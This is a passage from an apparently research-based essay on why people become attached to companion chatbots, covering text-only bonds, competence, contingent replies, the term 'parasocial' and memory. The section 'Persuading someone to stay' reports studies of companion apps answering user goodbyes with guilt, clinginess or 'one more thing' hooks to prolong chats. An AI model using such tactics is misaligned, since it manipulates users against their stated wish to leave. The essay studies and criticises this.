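Vera and Teddy communicate only in text, so an appealing face or voice can't have created her attachment. Kirk and colleagues' trial is stronger evidence for the same point, because the researchers changed separation distress by changing only what the chatbot wrote.

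Text alone can also affect people's lives outside the conversation. Fortune (2026) describes a 28-day study of 12,365 people, half of whom had personal conversations with AI chatbots while the rest went about their normal lives. Those who typed to a chatbot enjoyed the conversations, but they ended up lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group, ate more meals alone, and spent less time in person with friends and family. The study measured loneliness, not attachment, so it doesn't show that text creates a bond.

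A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), followed 183 people for 21 days and found that using a text-only companion had no significant overall effect on their social lives. A trial of that size with two equal groups would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations, so the two results may not conflict.

These findings are compatible with the YouTube prediction. They show that people can become attached without seeing or hearing a persona, while the prediction is that a more attractive persona creates a stronger bond than a less attractive one, other things equal. Someone who is fond of a text-only companion might be fonder still if it had a handsome face.

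Users of text-only companions may also respond to an appearance they have imagined. Vera may find Teddy's described looks attractive, but she liked Claude's manner well before it had any looks. Her attachment may have produced the good looks, the reverse of what the YouTube model assumes.

Other people may not imagine a body at all. In Chen's study, a woman who used DeepSeek and another who used ChatGPT each described their companion as a close friend of no specific gender. They could still picture something, but probably not a handsome man or a pretty woman. All five romantic companions had a definite gender. Imagined looks may matter more for romance than for friendship, although five romances are far too few to establish this.

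People may imagine a mind for a text-only chatbot rather than a face. The 21-day trial was partly about anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics such as consciousness and experience to things that may not have them. Participants with a stronger desire to connect with others saw the chatbot as more humanlike. This tendency could strengthen a bond without physical attraction.

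A fairly cheap experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give everyone the same text-only companion and show some users a description of an attractive person, others a description of a plain one, and the rest no description. The language model should not receive the description, because it might then write more flirtatiously. If imagined looks matter, the users shown the attractive description should have the strongest bond after a few weeks. If users already imagine someone they find attractive, those shown no description should bond just as strongly, and a later picture that doesn't match what they imagined might weaken the bond.

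## Task attraction: competence and usefulness

In the 1987 television study, task attraction and social attraction were both part of the path that led to attachment. If the same holds for chatbots, people should grow attached to a capable, reliable chatbot even if it has little charm, and a more accurate version should create a stronger bond even if its manner stays the same. Later surveys of YouTube viewers and music fans give mixed support for this.

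Competence might also lead to a bond indirectly. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to improve a letter, likes the result and comes back with other small jobs. After some weeks of good answers, they trust its judgement enough to ask whether they should send the letter at all, which means explaining why they and their sister stopped speaking. The chatbot responds kindly, they tell it more the next evening, and eventually they form a bond they never intended.

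*From Reliance to Overreliance* describes roughly the middle of this route. Its participants came to treat their companions' judgements and advice as reliable, which the paper calls parasocial trust. But the participants already had AI companions, so the study can't show how many people who use a chatbot for practical tasks come to trust it in this way.

The overall effect of usefulness on attachment could be small even if every step between them is real. The route runs from help to frequent use, then to trust, to disclosure, and finally to a bond. If each of these four links had a standardised coefficient of .50, which is large for this field, the effect of the whole chain would be .50⁴, or about .06. A survey would need roughly 2,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small, so a smaller survey that found no connection between usefulness and attachment would be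 weak evidence against the route.

### How companionships begin

The survey by Kirk and colleagues suggests that most companionships begin outside companion apps. But it's unclear from the article whether the figures for general-purpose AI (68%) and companion apps (5%) are shares of everyone surveyed or only of the third who had sought company or support from AI. If they are shares of everyone, the 68% includes people who used ChatGPT only for practical tasks, such as finding recipes.

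Even if all of the 5% who used companion apps were among the 33% who had sought companionship, they would make up only 15% of that group. At least 85% must have turned elsewhere for it, such as to a general-purpose assistant or a chatbot inside another app.

Heavy AI users were 11 times more likely than others to have sought these interactions. We would expect this if frequent practical use leads to companionship. However, people who talk to an AI for company also become heavy users by doing so.

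*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of how these relationships start. The researchers collected 1,506 top-ranked posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members, and used a language model to classify them. Only 16.7% of the posts, or about 250, included information on how the relationship began. The last column shows the published figures recalculated as shares of those posts.

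| How the relationship began | Share of all posts | Share of posts that say |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for productivity | 6.6% | 40% |
| Looking for entertainment | 1.8% | 11% |
| General curiosity | 1.5% | 9% |
| Other unintentional starts | 0.3% | 2% |
| Deliberately seeking a companion or support | 6.5% | 39% |

About three in five of these relationships began unintentionally, but they grew out of practical use no more often than out of a deliberate search. The article's overview makes practical use seem more common because it attributes all the unintentional starts (10.2% of posts) to productivity.

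Some members' stories fit the route better than others. One member had worked with a companion called Mac on creative projects and problem-solving for several months before the relationship became romantic. Another opened a ChatGPT account "to see what all the fuss was about", began adding emoji and saying please, and eventually gave the chatbot a name. Competence seems to have contributed to the first relationship, but there is no sign that it contributed to the second.

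Members also have a reason to describe their relationships as accidents. Outsiders mock them as lonely or desperate, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that someone who stumbled into love seems more rational than someone who went looking for a substitute. A second language model agreed only moderately with the first, so the classification also adds some error.

Posts in these communities are also limited as evidence about relationships, because many are about something else. For *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) used language models to code 5,504 posts from eight companion communities. Only 45% were about the user's own relationship with a bot, even though the search terms favoured words about relationships and attachment.

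Surveys of Character.AI users also suggest that many companionships are unplanned. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, a summary of research on the service, reports that 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. Some of them may have had companionship as a secondary reason from the start. People also mostly use Character.AI for fun, so competence probably contributes little to any drift toward companionship there, and any reason to keep coming back may be enough.

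The share of bonds that begin with practical use also depends on how many people use chatbots for practical reasons. Suppose 9,700 of 10,000 new users come for practical reasons and 300 come for company. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second form a bond, 97 bonds will be unplanned and 60 planned. Most bonds would then be unplanned, much as on Reddit, even though the users looking for company were 20 times as likely to form one. The origin stories show that practical use can come before attachment, but not that usefulness makes attachment more likely.

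### Helpfulness when warmth or the topic changes

The randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues shows more clearly that attachment can change while perceived usefulness doesn't. After every conversation, participants rated how helpful the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. The warm versions scored only 0.22 points higher than the cold ones (95% confidence interval −1.85 to 2.29), and the difference didn't change noticeably over the month. But the warm versions increased separation distress by about six points.

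Greater helpfulness therefore can't explain much of warmth's effect on separation distress. Even on the generous assumption that each extra point of helpfulness added a full point of distress, the warm chatbots' advantage in helpfulness would account for 0.22 of the six points, or about 4%. At the top of the confidence interval, it would account for less than 40%.

Usefulness and attachment diverged more sharply when participants were compared by conversation topic. Half the participants talked about their emotional and personal lives, and the other half debated UK policy with a chatbot that argued for one side. The table shows how the first group differed from the second, in points on 0-to-100 scales.

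| What participants rated | Emotional minus political |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −4.34 |
| Reliance | +8.61 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +6.66 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +3.52 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +7.50 |

People who discussed their own lives relied on the chatbot more but found it less helpful. The difference in reliance grew from 7.21 points in the first week to 10.06 in the fourth. The helpfulness of emotional conversations fell relative to political ones by 0.28 points per session, or about five points over the month. If people relied on the chatbot mainly because it was competent, reliance and helpfulness should have risen or fallen together.

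Reading this as evidence against competence has two problems. First, the helpfulness ratings may reflect the topics more than the chatbot. A ten-minute conversation can clarify a policy debate but rarely resolves marital problems, so the same chatbot might seem less helpful with them. Second, one of the two reliance statements was about using the chatbot's information or following its advice. A debate about tax policy leaves a person with little to act on, unlike advice about sleep, which they can try that night.

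The trial did not vary competence, since all five versions came from the same model and performed about equally well on most standard tests. Competence therefore can't explain the differences between them, but it may have contributed to the attachment people felt to all five. Even the cold chatbots gave fluent, well-informed answers. A chatbot that kept misunderstanding people might have had little appeal, however warm it was.

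### Relying on a chatbot and needing it

A programmer facing a deadline can rely on a chatbot for practical help without depending on it emotionally. One way to distinguish the two is to offer the user an equally capable replacement with a different name and manner. Someone who relies on the chatbot only for practical help should be satisfied once the replacement has the old files, while someone who is emotionally dependent would still miss the old chatbot.

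In 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the more capable GPT-5 and temporarily withdrew the older model, which provided a rough version of this test. Pataranutaporn and colleagues quote members of the Reddit community who grieved for their companions despite GPT-5's greater competence. One found GPT-5 "kinda heartless in comparison", and another had applied for a 13-hour work shift to pay for access to GPT-4o. Members also called their companions loving (13.3% of posts) or understanding (13.3%) more often than intelligent (8.0%). However, these people were already attached, so competence may have mattered more to them at the start. Users happy with GPT-5 also had less reason to post.

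Practical reliance and emotional dependence are harder to separate when the task is personal. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their husband wants advice, but may also want comfort. The reliance score in Kirk's trial combines practical and emotional reliance. Its other statement was about wishing to discuss problems or decisions with the chatbot between sessions, which could reflect a need for advice or for company. Answers to the two statements overlapped considerably, with a correlation of .69.

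Even so, the trial's results suggest that reliance and emotional dependence respond to different features. Warmth raised separation distress more than twice as much as it raised reliance. Emotional topics had a large effect on reliance, but Kirk and colleagues don't list separation distress among the measures those topics raised. Discussing personal problems with a chatbot seems to make people want its help with them, and its warmth seems to make them sadder to leave.

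*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found signs of both kinds of dependence among young adults. Dependent users turned to chatbots more often than non-dependent users, and the two groups differed in how much they used chatbots to save effort, which seems like practical reliance. But how the chatbot "validates or supports my thoughts and feelings" was the only one of 15 design features that might have affected their use to clearly separate the groups. With 15 comparisons, one could stand out by chance. The study also found that existing dependence scales didn't match participants' own views of whether they were dependent, so a scale may classify people as dependent when they consider the chatbot merely convenient.

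### Conversation type, trust and liking in the ChatGPT trial

In their month-long ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues also varied what people talked about. Some participants had personal conversations, some had non-personal ones, and the rest could talk about anything. If usefulness alone caused emotional dependence, participants who had non-personal conversations should have become dependent too.

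The first version of the article seemed to support this. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence, while non-personal ones were associated with greater dependence among heavy users. That version also used the term "technology-dependent" for a pattern of mostly practical use. But in the revised version, conversation type, like voice, had no significant effect on any outcome. The result for heavy users also has the same weakness as the one for voice, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot.

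There was no effect in Fang's trial, which is compatible with the large effect on reliance in Kirk's. Fang's team measured emotional dependence, which doesn't rise just because someone acts on advice. The comparison groups also differed, since debating policy with a chatbot that takes a side is not much like an ordinary practical conversation with ChatGPT.

Fang and colleagues also explored which participants became more dependent. Both the first version and the revised article associate trust in the chatbot and social attraction to it with greater emotional dependence. In the first version, the coefficients were .13 for trust and .04 for social attraction. Trust is close to task attraction, but neither version justifies concluding that competence matters three times as much as likeability.

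The problem is that a raw coefficient depends on the units of the scale. It estimates how much dependence rises when trust or social attraction rises by one point, and one point can be a big step on one scale and a tiny step on another. Suppose trust is an average score from 1 to 5, while social attraction is the sum of six answers and runs from 6 to 30, as on McCroskey's form. Moving from the bottom to the top of each scale would then change dependence by

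.13 × 4 = .52 for trust, and .04 × 24 = .96 for social attraction.

Social attraction would then look almost twice as important. If both scales ran from 1 to 5, its figure would be .04 × 4 = .16, and trust would again look more important. Standardised coefficients avoid this problem but could still mislead here, because people who like a chatbot also tend to trust it, and a statistical model may struggle to separate the effects of liking and trust.

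The direction of influence is also uncertain. Trust may lead people to confide in a chatbot and then depend on it, as in the longer route, or people who already depend on a chatbot may trust it because they would find it painful not to.

### A cause of attachment or only of exposure?

The evidence so far leaves two main possibilities. Competence might cause attachment directly, because people admire a capable persona and feel safe relying on it. Or it might only give people a reason to keep returning until something else, such as warmth or feeling understood, creates the bond.

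The exposure reading fits more of the evidence, including the studies of radio hosts and online teachers, which found no clear link between competence and a bond. If repeated use is what matters, it is also easier to explain how people who use a chatbot for entertainment or out of curiosity can find companionship they hadn't planned on.

Exposure may create attachment, but this is less certain. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), a five-week study of 149 people, participants encouraged to use AI socially and emotionally reported a rise of about 33 points in attachment. But the encouragement changed both how much people used AI and what they used it for, so the same amount of practical use might have had a much smaller effect.

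Kirk's trial can't show which of the two readings is right, partly because it fixed exposure. Participants were paid to talk to the chatbot every weekday, so someone who found it useless still came back the next day, when in ordinary life they would probably have stopped. The trial therefore couldn't test whether competence matters by keeping people using the chatbot, which is the most likely way it would matter.

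An experiment could compare the two readings by varying both competence and freedom of use. Everyone would talk to the same language model with the same moderately warm manner, but only half would have a version with a calculator, web search and access to their calendar. The other version would politely say when it couldn't do something instead of inventing an answer. Within each half, the researchers would randomly assign people either to a fixed ten-minute session every day or to use the chatbot as much or as little as they liked.

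| | Fixed daily sessions | Free use |
|---|---|---|
| If competence causes attachment directly | Stronger bond with the more capable version | Stronger bond with the more capable version |
| If competence only causes exposure | No difference | Stronger bond with the more capable version, through more use |

The fixed sessions are essential because, without them, the researchers would have to compare people who had chosen to use the two versions equally often. Someone who keeps using the less capable version every day probably has another reason to like it, which would bias the comparison.

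The researchers would need to measure social as well as task attraction, in case the extra tools also made the chatbot seem friendlier. They should also ask about trust and personal disclosure. If people with fixed sessions bonded more strongly with the capable version and confided in it more, trust would be a likely explanation. A stronger bond without more confiding would look more like admiration.

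If the tools raised task attraction by a full standard deviation and the coefficient for task attraction from the Malaysian YouTube survey (.20) applied, the experiment would need about 390 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the direct effect. It would also have to last longer than the existing trials, because four weeks may be enough to show whether people come back, but not whether a bond follows. Mac's partner described several months of working together before romance, and Vera told Claude that she loved it about two years after she first gave it small jobs.

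## What changes when the persona replies

Researchers first linked attraction to attachment by studying personas who couldn't reply to their audience. A newsreader says the same words whatever a viewer says or does. Claude's replies to Vera were contingent, meaning their content depended on what she had just said. Such replies might create closeness that has little to do with how likeable, handsome or capable a persona is.

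### Horton and Wohl's four properties

In a passage that Hartmann quotes in Forster's handbook, Horton and Wohl described parasocial interaction as "one-sided, nondialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". "Nondialectical" means without real dialogue. Interaction with a companion chatbot has only some of these properties.

| Property | Television host | Companion chatbot |
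|---|---|---|
| One-sided | The viewer's reactions never reach the host | The user's messages shape the replies, but probably only the user has feelings |
| Without dialogue | The host can only guess what viewers answer | The chatbot responds to what the user wrote |
| Controlled by the performer | The host and broadcaster decide what happens | The user chooses the topic and often the persona, but the company controls the model |
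| Incapable of mutual development | One viewer cannot change the host's behaviour | The chatbot adjusts during a conversation, and between conversations if it has memory |

Lack of dialogue is the property that most clearly does not apply to chatbots, though Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024) dispute even this in *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*. They describe a chat as two lines of one-way communication because they think a language model cannot understand the situation it is writing about. But a reply can depend on the user's message even if the model does not understand it. If Vera writes that her dog is ill, Claude's reply is about the dog, which is more dialogue than television offers. The claim about understanding is also harder to defend for current models than it was for those of early 2024.

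Schramm's encyclopedia entry *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships* calls communication one-sided when the persona's actions reach the user but the user's reactions can't reach the persona. A relationship with a chatbot isn't one-sided in that sense, but it may be in the sense that only the human has feelings. Researchers studying television had little reason to separate these two meanings, because a newsreader who never hears from a viewer can't return the viewer's affection either.

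Control now belongs partly to the user and partly to the company. Vera could give Claude a new name and a woodworker's biography, which no viewer could do to a newsreader. But Teddy doesn't control its own behavior the way a television host does. Anthropic trains the underlying model and can change or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Horton and Wohl's account of the performer's control therefore applies better to the company, which the user never talks to.

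Mutual development is possible to some extent. A chatbot can pick up a user's joke and return to it later in the conversation, or drop a subject that upset them. To do this a week later, it needs memory that carries over between conversations. Even with that memory, an argument may change the user's mind, while the model itself normally stays the same and only has more text to work from.

### What a contingent reply adds

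In the interpersonal process model of intimacy, which the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed in 1988, closeness comes from feeling understood, validated and cared for. One person reveals something personal, the other responds, and the first person interprets the response. If they feel understood, they are likely to reveal more. A television viewer can take only the first step, because a newsreader can't hear or respond to a viewer who talks about their divorce.

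The model depends on the person feeling understood, which can happen whether or not the chatbot understands anything. Maeda and Quan-Haase argue that users help produce this feeling by filling in what a chatbot's words leave out. "That sounds exhausting" fits almost any complaint, but a tired parent may take it as a response to their own week. People do the same with each other, since a friend who nods at the right moment may not be listening.

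Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor's social penetration theory covers a longer period. In this theory, people become closer over repeated conversations as they tell each other more, and more personal, things, and closeness then makes further disclosure easier. The theory fits chatbots less well because disclosure should go both ways, and a chatbot's personal revelations are usually invented. Invented disclosure can still bring people closer, as it may have done for Kleinert's students, but it can also put them off, as when the robotic Cure claimed someone else's pain.

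Some users don't seem to mind that the exchange is unequal. *Beyond Human Bonds* (Nikolajczyk, Maier, Prawitz and Dogruel, 2026) reports on interviews with 12 Replika users. Their relationships with Replika went through stages similar to those between people, and the users' self-disclosure was key to deepening them. But the users got emotional benefits without expecting Replika to confide or need anything in return. This fits Reis and Shaver's model better than social penetration theory, because in their model one person's disclosure and the other's response are enough for intimacy. Twelve interviews can't show how common this is. People who wanted a partner with secrets of their own might also have given up on Replika early, so the sample might have missed them.

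Contingent replies also appeal to users of general-purpose assistants. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 200 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30. Users of both were drawn to emotional resonance and personalised responses, although only Replika is designed for companionship. A company can leave out a face or a flirtatious manner, but a chatbot has to respond to what people write to be useful.

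### Why the three attractions leave this out

McCroskey and McCain's questionnaire doesn't measure the exchange because respondents use it to rate the other person. Someone who has only watched a persona can judge whether the persona might be a friend, looks handsome or could get a job done. None of the statements covers whether the persona responded well to what the respondent said.

Television viewers all saw the same performance, but two people can use the same chatbot, with the same manner, and have very different exchanges. If each writes about the death of a parent, one may get a list of funeral directors and the other a reply that puts into words what she had been struggling to say.

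Feeling understood probably also makes a chatbot seem more like a friend, so a social attraction score would capture some of the effect but not show where it came from. A company that found high social attraction might tone down the chatbot's jokes and affection, even if users valued how well its replies fitted what they had said.

An experiment could separate the effect of the persona's warmth from the effect of how well its replies fit the user's messages. Everyone would talk to the same warm persona, but for half the participants the model would receive only a one-line summary of each message's topic instead of the message itself. Its replies would still be friendly and roughly relevant, but they couldn't respond to details. If attachment was weaker in this group while ratings of the persona's warmth stayed the same, the fit of the replies would matter apart from warmth. The researchers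 would also have to measure task attraction, since a chatbot that keeps missing details may seem incompetent.

### Companion users and a new chatbot

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, measured the exchange as well as the persona. They surveyed 303 American adults who used Replika or Character.ai and tested a four-stage model. In this model, how users think of their companion, for example as intelligent or humanlike, affects their parasocial experience. That experience affects how much they engage with the companion and disclose to it, which in turn affects outcomes such as attachment and dependence.

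The researchers had several measures for each stage, which gave 7 × 4 × 6 × 5 = 840 possible chains. All 700 chains that excluded the positive or negative tone of what people disclosed were statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because so many chains are probably significant only because most of the answers rise and fall together.

When the other measures in the same stage were held constant, perceived agency was the only one of the seven ways of thinking about the companion that consistently predicted parasocial experience. With the same control, scores on a version of the PSI-Scale, which includes an item about feeling comfortable "as if I am with a friend", consistently predicted engagement and disclosure, and engagement consistently predicted attachment and dependence.

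"Agency" in this survey means the capacity to think, plan, remember, communicate and recognise emotions. Thinking and planning are close to task attraction, but communicating and recognising emotions are closer to responding well. The result therefore can't show whether people felt closer to companions that seemed capable or to ones that seemed responsive.

The indirect effect of agency on attachment, through the PSI-Scale and engagement, was .265. If the three links were equally strong, each would be about .64, because .64³ = .26. Overlap between the questions probably explains part of the effect's size, since feeling as if one is with a friend, being engaged with another mind and being attached are similar things to ask about. Hwang and colleagues also acknowledge that their analyses can't establish causes.

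For their second study, they invited some of these users to talk to a new chatbot, Study Bot, once a week for four weeks. Study Bot was GPT-4.1 with a four-sentence instruction to act as a companion, listen and keep its replies short. It had no face or distinctive personality, but it received the text of earlier sessions. After each session, participants answered the same questions about Study Bot that they had answered about their own companion. The table shows how many points higher they rated their own companion on seven-point scales.

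| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the chatbot is aware of the user | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Friend-like bond (PSI-Scale) | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Closeness, including seeing it as irreplaceable | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that people's views of Study Bot and of their own companions began to converge in the third week. The gaps did shrink from then on, but mainly after widening in the second week. On the PSI-Scale, the gap was slightly larger at the end than at the beginning. This looks more like recovery from a disappointing second session than steady growth of a new bond. Study Bot's high ratings in the first week probably carried over from the companions people already had.

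Most of the recovery was probably real, though some could be due to people dropping out. Of the 110 participants in the first week, 95 took part in the second and 84 in the fourth, and the less engaged were more likely to leave. But for the loss of those last 11 people to reduce the PSI-Scale gap from 1.01 to 0.64 by itself, they would have had to rate Study Bot about 3.2 points lower than those who stayed (0.37 × 95 / 11), which is more than half the length of the scale.

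The researchers also extended their fitted curves and estimated that most of the gaps would close after a few more sessions. But the curves are parabolas, so extending them further would show people preferring Study Bot by an ever larger margin. They are therefore a poor guide to what happens after the fourth week.

The first row of the table is the most relevant to contingent replies. In every week, a generic chatbot gave people about as strong a sense of mutual awareness as the companion they had chosen, with no detectable gap. But people still saw their own companion as more of a friend and harder to replace. A chatbot that replies competently may therefore create the sense of a two-way exchange almost at once, while a lasting relationship requires something more. All the participants already had a companion, so newcomers might respond differently.

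### The dispute over the word "parasocial"

Hartmann, in Forster's handbook, calls the difficulty of applying the concept of parasocial interaction to new media the "interactivity problem". Parasocial interaction was supposed to be an illusion of exchange, so it is unclear what should count as parasocial when the exchange is real. The problem arose with streamers and influencers, who answer some of their followers but not all. Hartmann describes an experiment by Wulf and colleagues in which a streamer thanked viewers by username, thanked them as a group or did not thank them. Viewers thanked by name felt the strongest sense of exchange, followed by those thanked as a group and then those not thanked. For Hartmann, only the feeling of those thanked as a group would be parasocial, because the streamer really had interacted with the viewers thanked by name.

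According to Hartmann, the concept can still apply online if a person wrongly feels that an interaction is reciprocal, that it is directed at them personally or that the intimacy is shared. Chatbot users are right that the interaction is reciprocal, at least in the sense that the chatbot responds to them, and that its replies are directed at them. In 1957, Horton and Anselm Strauss wrote that even a face-to-face relationship is likely to become parasocial when the audience is too large for a speaker to address each person individually. A popular chatbot has a larger audience than most television hosts, yet it addresses each user individually.

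The remaining condition is shared intimacy, and the user is probably wrong about that. Hartmann's chapter is inconsistent about whether one illusion is enough, because the abstract joins the three conditions with "and" while the conclusion joins them with "or". Either way, Hartmann explicitly excludes chatbots. Other fields already study why people treat machines as social, and calling all such interactions parasocial would broaden the concept until it lost its meaning.

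Whether the persona can reply also affects measurement. One common questionnaire includes the statement that the persona "reacted to what I said or did", and Hartmann notes that respondents usually agree with it less than with the other statements. Agreement from a television viewer is evidence of an illusion, but a chatbot does react to its user, so a user who agrees is accurately reporting what happened.

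Maeda and Quan-Haase still call these relationships parasocial because they think the reciprocity is illusory. They argue that a chatbot doesn't choose to care about someone and replies kindly even to people who are rude to it. It also has no stake in the relationship, whereas a celebrity depends on fans for income and has to meet their expectations. Their article offers a conceptual framework and no new data, so it can show how the term might apply to chatbots but not whether the comparison predicts anything.

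Newsreaders have feelings, so a lack of feelings can't be what made a viewer's relationship with one parasocial. People who call chatbot relationships parasocial could instead say that the closeness isn't returned, whatever the reason. The newsreader has never heard of the viewer, a fictional character doesn't exist, and a chatbot probably feels nothing. But that definition would also cover someone in love with a colleague who answers politely and never thinks about it again, which wouldn't normally be called parasocial.

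The company behind a companion app also has a stake in the relationship, because it may earn money when people stay attached. In this respect, the app resembles a celebrity more than Maeda and Quan-Haase's comparison suggests.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, describe these relationships without depending on the word. They collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and used keywords and a language model to find those that seemed to be written by teenagers about relying on chatbots. They then grouped 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts into 53 topics.

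Their account has three parts. Contingent communication means the chatbot responds to what the user says, and relational continuity means the two seem to have a shared past. Perceived subjectivity means the user sees the chatbot as a someone, whether or not it has feelings. People who reject the word "parasocial" tend to emphasise the first two parts, while those who keep it emphasise that the subjectivity is only perceived. The two groups could agree on all the facts about Teddy and still disagree about what to call Vera's relationship.

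The posts also suggest that correcting the illusion wouldn't be enough to end the attachment. Users knew that their companions were artificial but still felt guilt, obligation and grief. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and distress, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common these feelings are. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 5% of those their classifier labelled as teenagers' were mislabelled, and it missed about a quarter of those it should have found.

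Separating interaction from relationship helps with the predictions about attraction. "Parasocial relationship" still describes a lasting bond in which only the human has feelings, but "parasocial interaction" is more misleading because the user's sense of a two-way exchange is largely accurate. Findings that depend on viewers imagining a response may therefore not carry over to chatbots.

### Persuading someone to stay

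A chatbot can answer a person's goodbye with a reason to stay, whereas a television host can ask everyone to stay tuned but can't tell when one viewer is about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how often companion apps respond to goodbyes this way and whether it keeps users talking.

People said goodbye to the chatbot in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness companion, and in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell, and more than half of the longest did, so the people who talk most give an app the most chances to respond to a goodbye.

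The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six apps to see what the apps do with these opportunities. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app and judged 59% emotionally manipulative for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai, 13.5% for Chai and 0% for Flourish.

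The article's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish, and including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%. The abstract also refers to "real farewells", although no human user sent them. The replies were real, but the audit can't show what produced them. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character written as jealous might cling to people even if the company hadn't planned it. The company could still prevent this, and Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave.

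De Freitas and colleagues then ran an experiment to test whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye message. Each participant received one of six randomly assigned replies and could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. The table shows what people did on average after each reply.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Further time (seconds) | Further messages |
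|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.23 |
| Mentions "one more thing" it wants to say | 98 | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 63 | 1.59 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.93 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the plain goodbye did. The most effective one produced nearly 16 times as many messages (up to 14 times, according to the article), mainly because people wrote almost nothing after a plain goodbye. The absolute difference was about 3.4 messages and 82 seconds. If someone said goodbye once a day and the effect never faded, that would add up to about eight hours a year. The delay might matter more to someone trying to sleep or to quit.

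Many of those who kept writing still wanted to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people wrote again after a manipulative reply. In 75%, the person repeated that they were leaving. In 43%, they were polite about it, and one participant told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too". Curiosity helped explain the effect of "one more thing", and anger helped explain why people wrote more after each of the five manipulative replies, but enjoyment did not explain the extra messages.

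In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply kept people talking as effectively after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Few people could have formed a bond with Jessie in five minutes, and participants expected no more enjoyment from continuing than they did after a plain goodbye. None of the three attractions seems necessary for such a reply to keep someone talking.

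Guilt had no detectable effect, but it could have one in a longer relationship. It is odd to hear "I need you" from a chatbot you met fifteen minutes ago, and some participants called it creepy or laughed at it. Vera might find the same words much harder to ignore if they came from Teddy. The teenagers' posts about guilt and obligation suggest this, but no experiment has tested it on people with an established companion.

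Companies might avoid these tactics if they drove customers away. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a farewell exchange from an imaginary app and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 74 when the chatbot grabbed the user's arm and 70 when it said it needed them, compared with 46 after a neutral reply. After "one more thing" it was 43, not significantly different from neutral.

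People did see "one more thing" as more manipulative than the neutral reply. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement of a talk by De Freitas, adds that noticing manipulative intent makes people less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. This may protect some users in the moment, but it didn't make them noticeably more willing to abandon the app. The reply that kept people longest had no detectable downside for the company, so market pressure alone is unlikely to make the company drop it.

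## What changes when the persona remembers

A chatbot can reply well to a message without knowing anything else about the person who wrote it. But if Vera tells Claude on Monday that her dog is ill, Claude needs some information from that conversation to ask on Tuesday how the dog is doing. The television and YouTube studies offer little basis for predicting how this kind of memory affects attachment, because neither path model included a persona's consistency from one session to the next, and none of the personas remembered their viewers.

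### How a chatbot remembers

A language model normally keeps nothing from a conversation after writing a reply, so the app sends it the whole conversation so far with each new message. The model starts a new conversation with no information from earlier ones unless the app has saved some.

*Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) describes several memory systems. One of them, MemoryBank, retrieves and updates saved memories, and decides how long to keep each one based on its age and importance. The app adds the retrieved text to what the model reads before it replies. It usually supplies the persona the same way, as a written description included every time.

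| What carries over | How it works | What the user experiences |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The app resends the text so far | The chatbot follows what they are saying |
| Stored facts | The app saves facts or summaries and adds some of them to later conversations | The chatbot seems to know them |
| The persona description | The app adds the same description to every conversation | The same character seems to be there each time |

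Continuity also depends on the model, because two models with the same biography and memories will still write differently. A company can therefore change a companion a great deal by switching models, without deleting anything.

Television viewers have continuity too, since a newsreader has much the same manner every night, but the newsreader learns nothing about them. A chatbot can collect more information about its user than the user learns about it. Over two years, an assistant with memory could store a lot about Vera's illness, her husband and her dogs, while she has little to discover about Teddy beyond the biography she gave it.

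Memory might deepen attachment by giving people a shared history with the chatbot, such as jokes that refer to earlier conversations. It should also help them feel known, because the chatbot can better fit its replies to what they have told it about their situation. Memory also makes leaving harder, since people would have to tell a new chatbot everything again. Having to start over could keep people using a chatbot they don't care about, so it predicts continued use more clearly than it predicts a bond.

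### A month with and without memory

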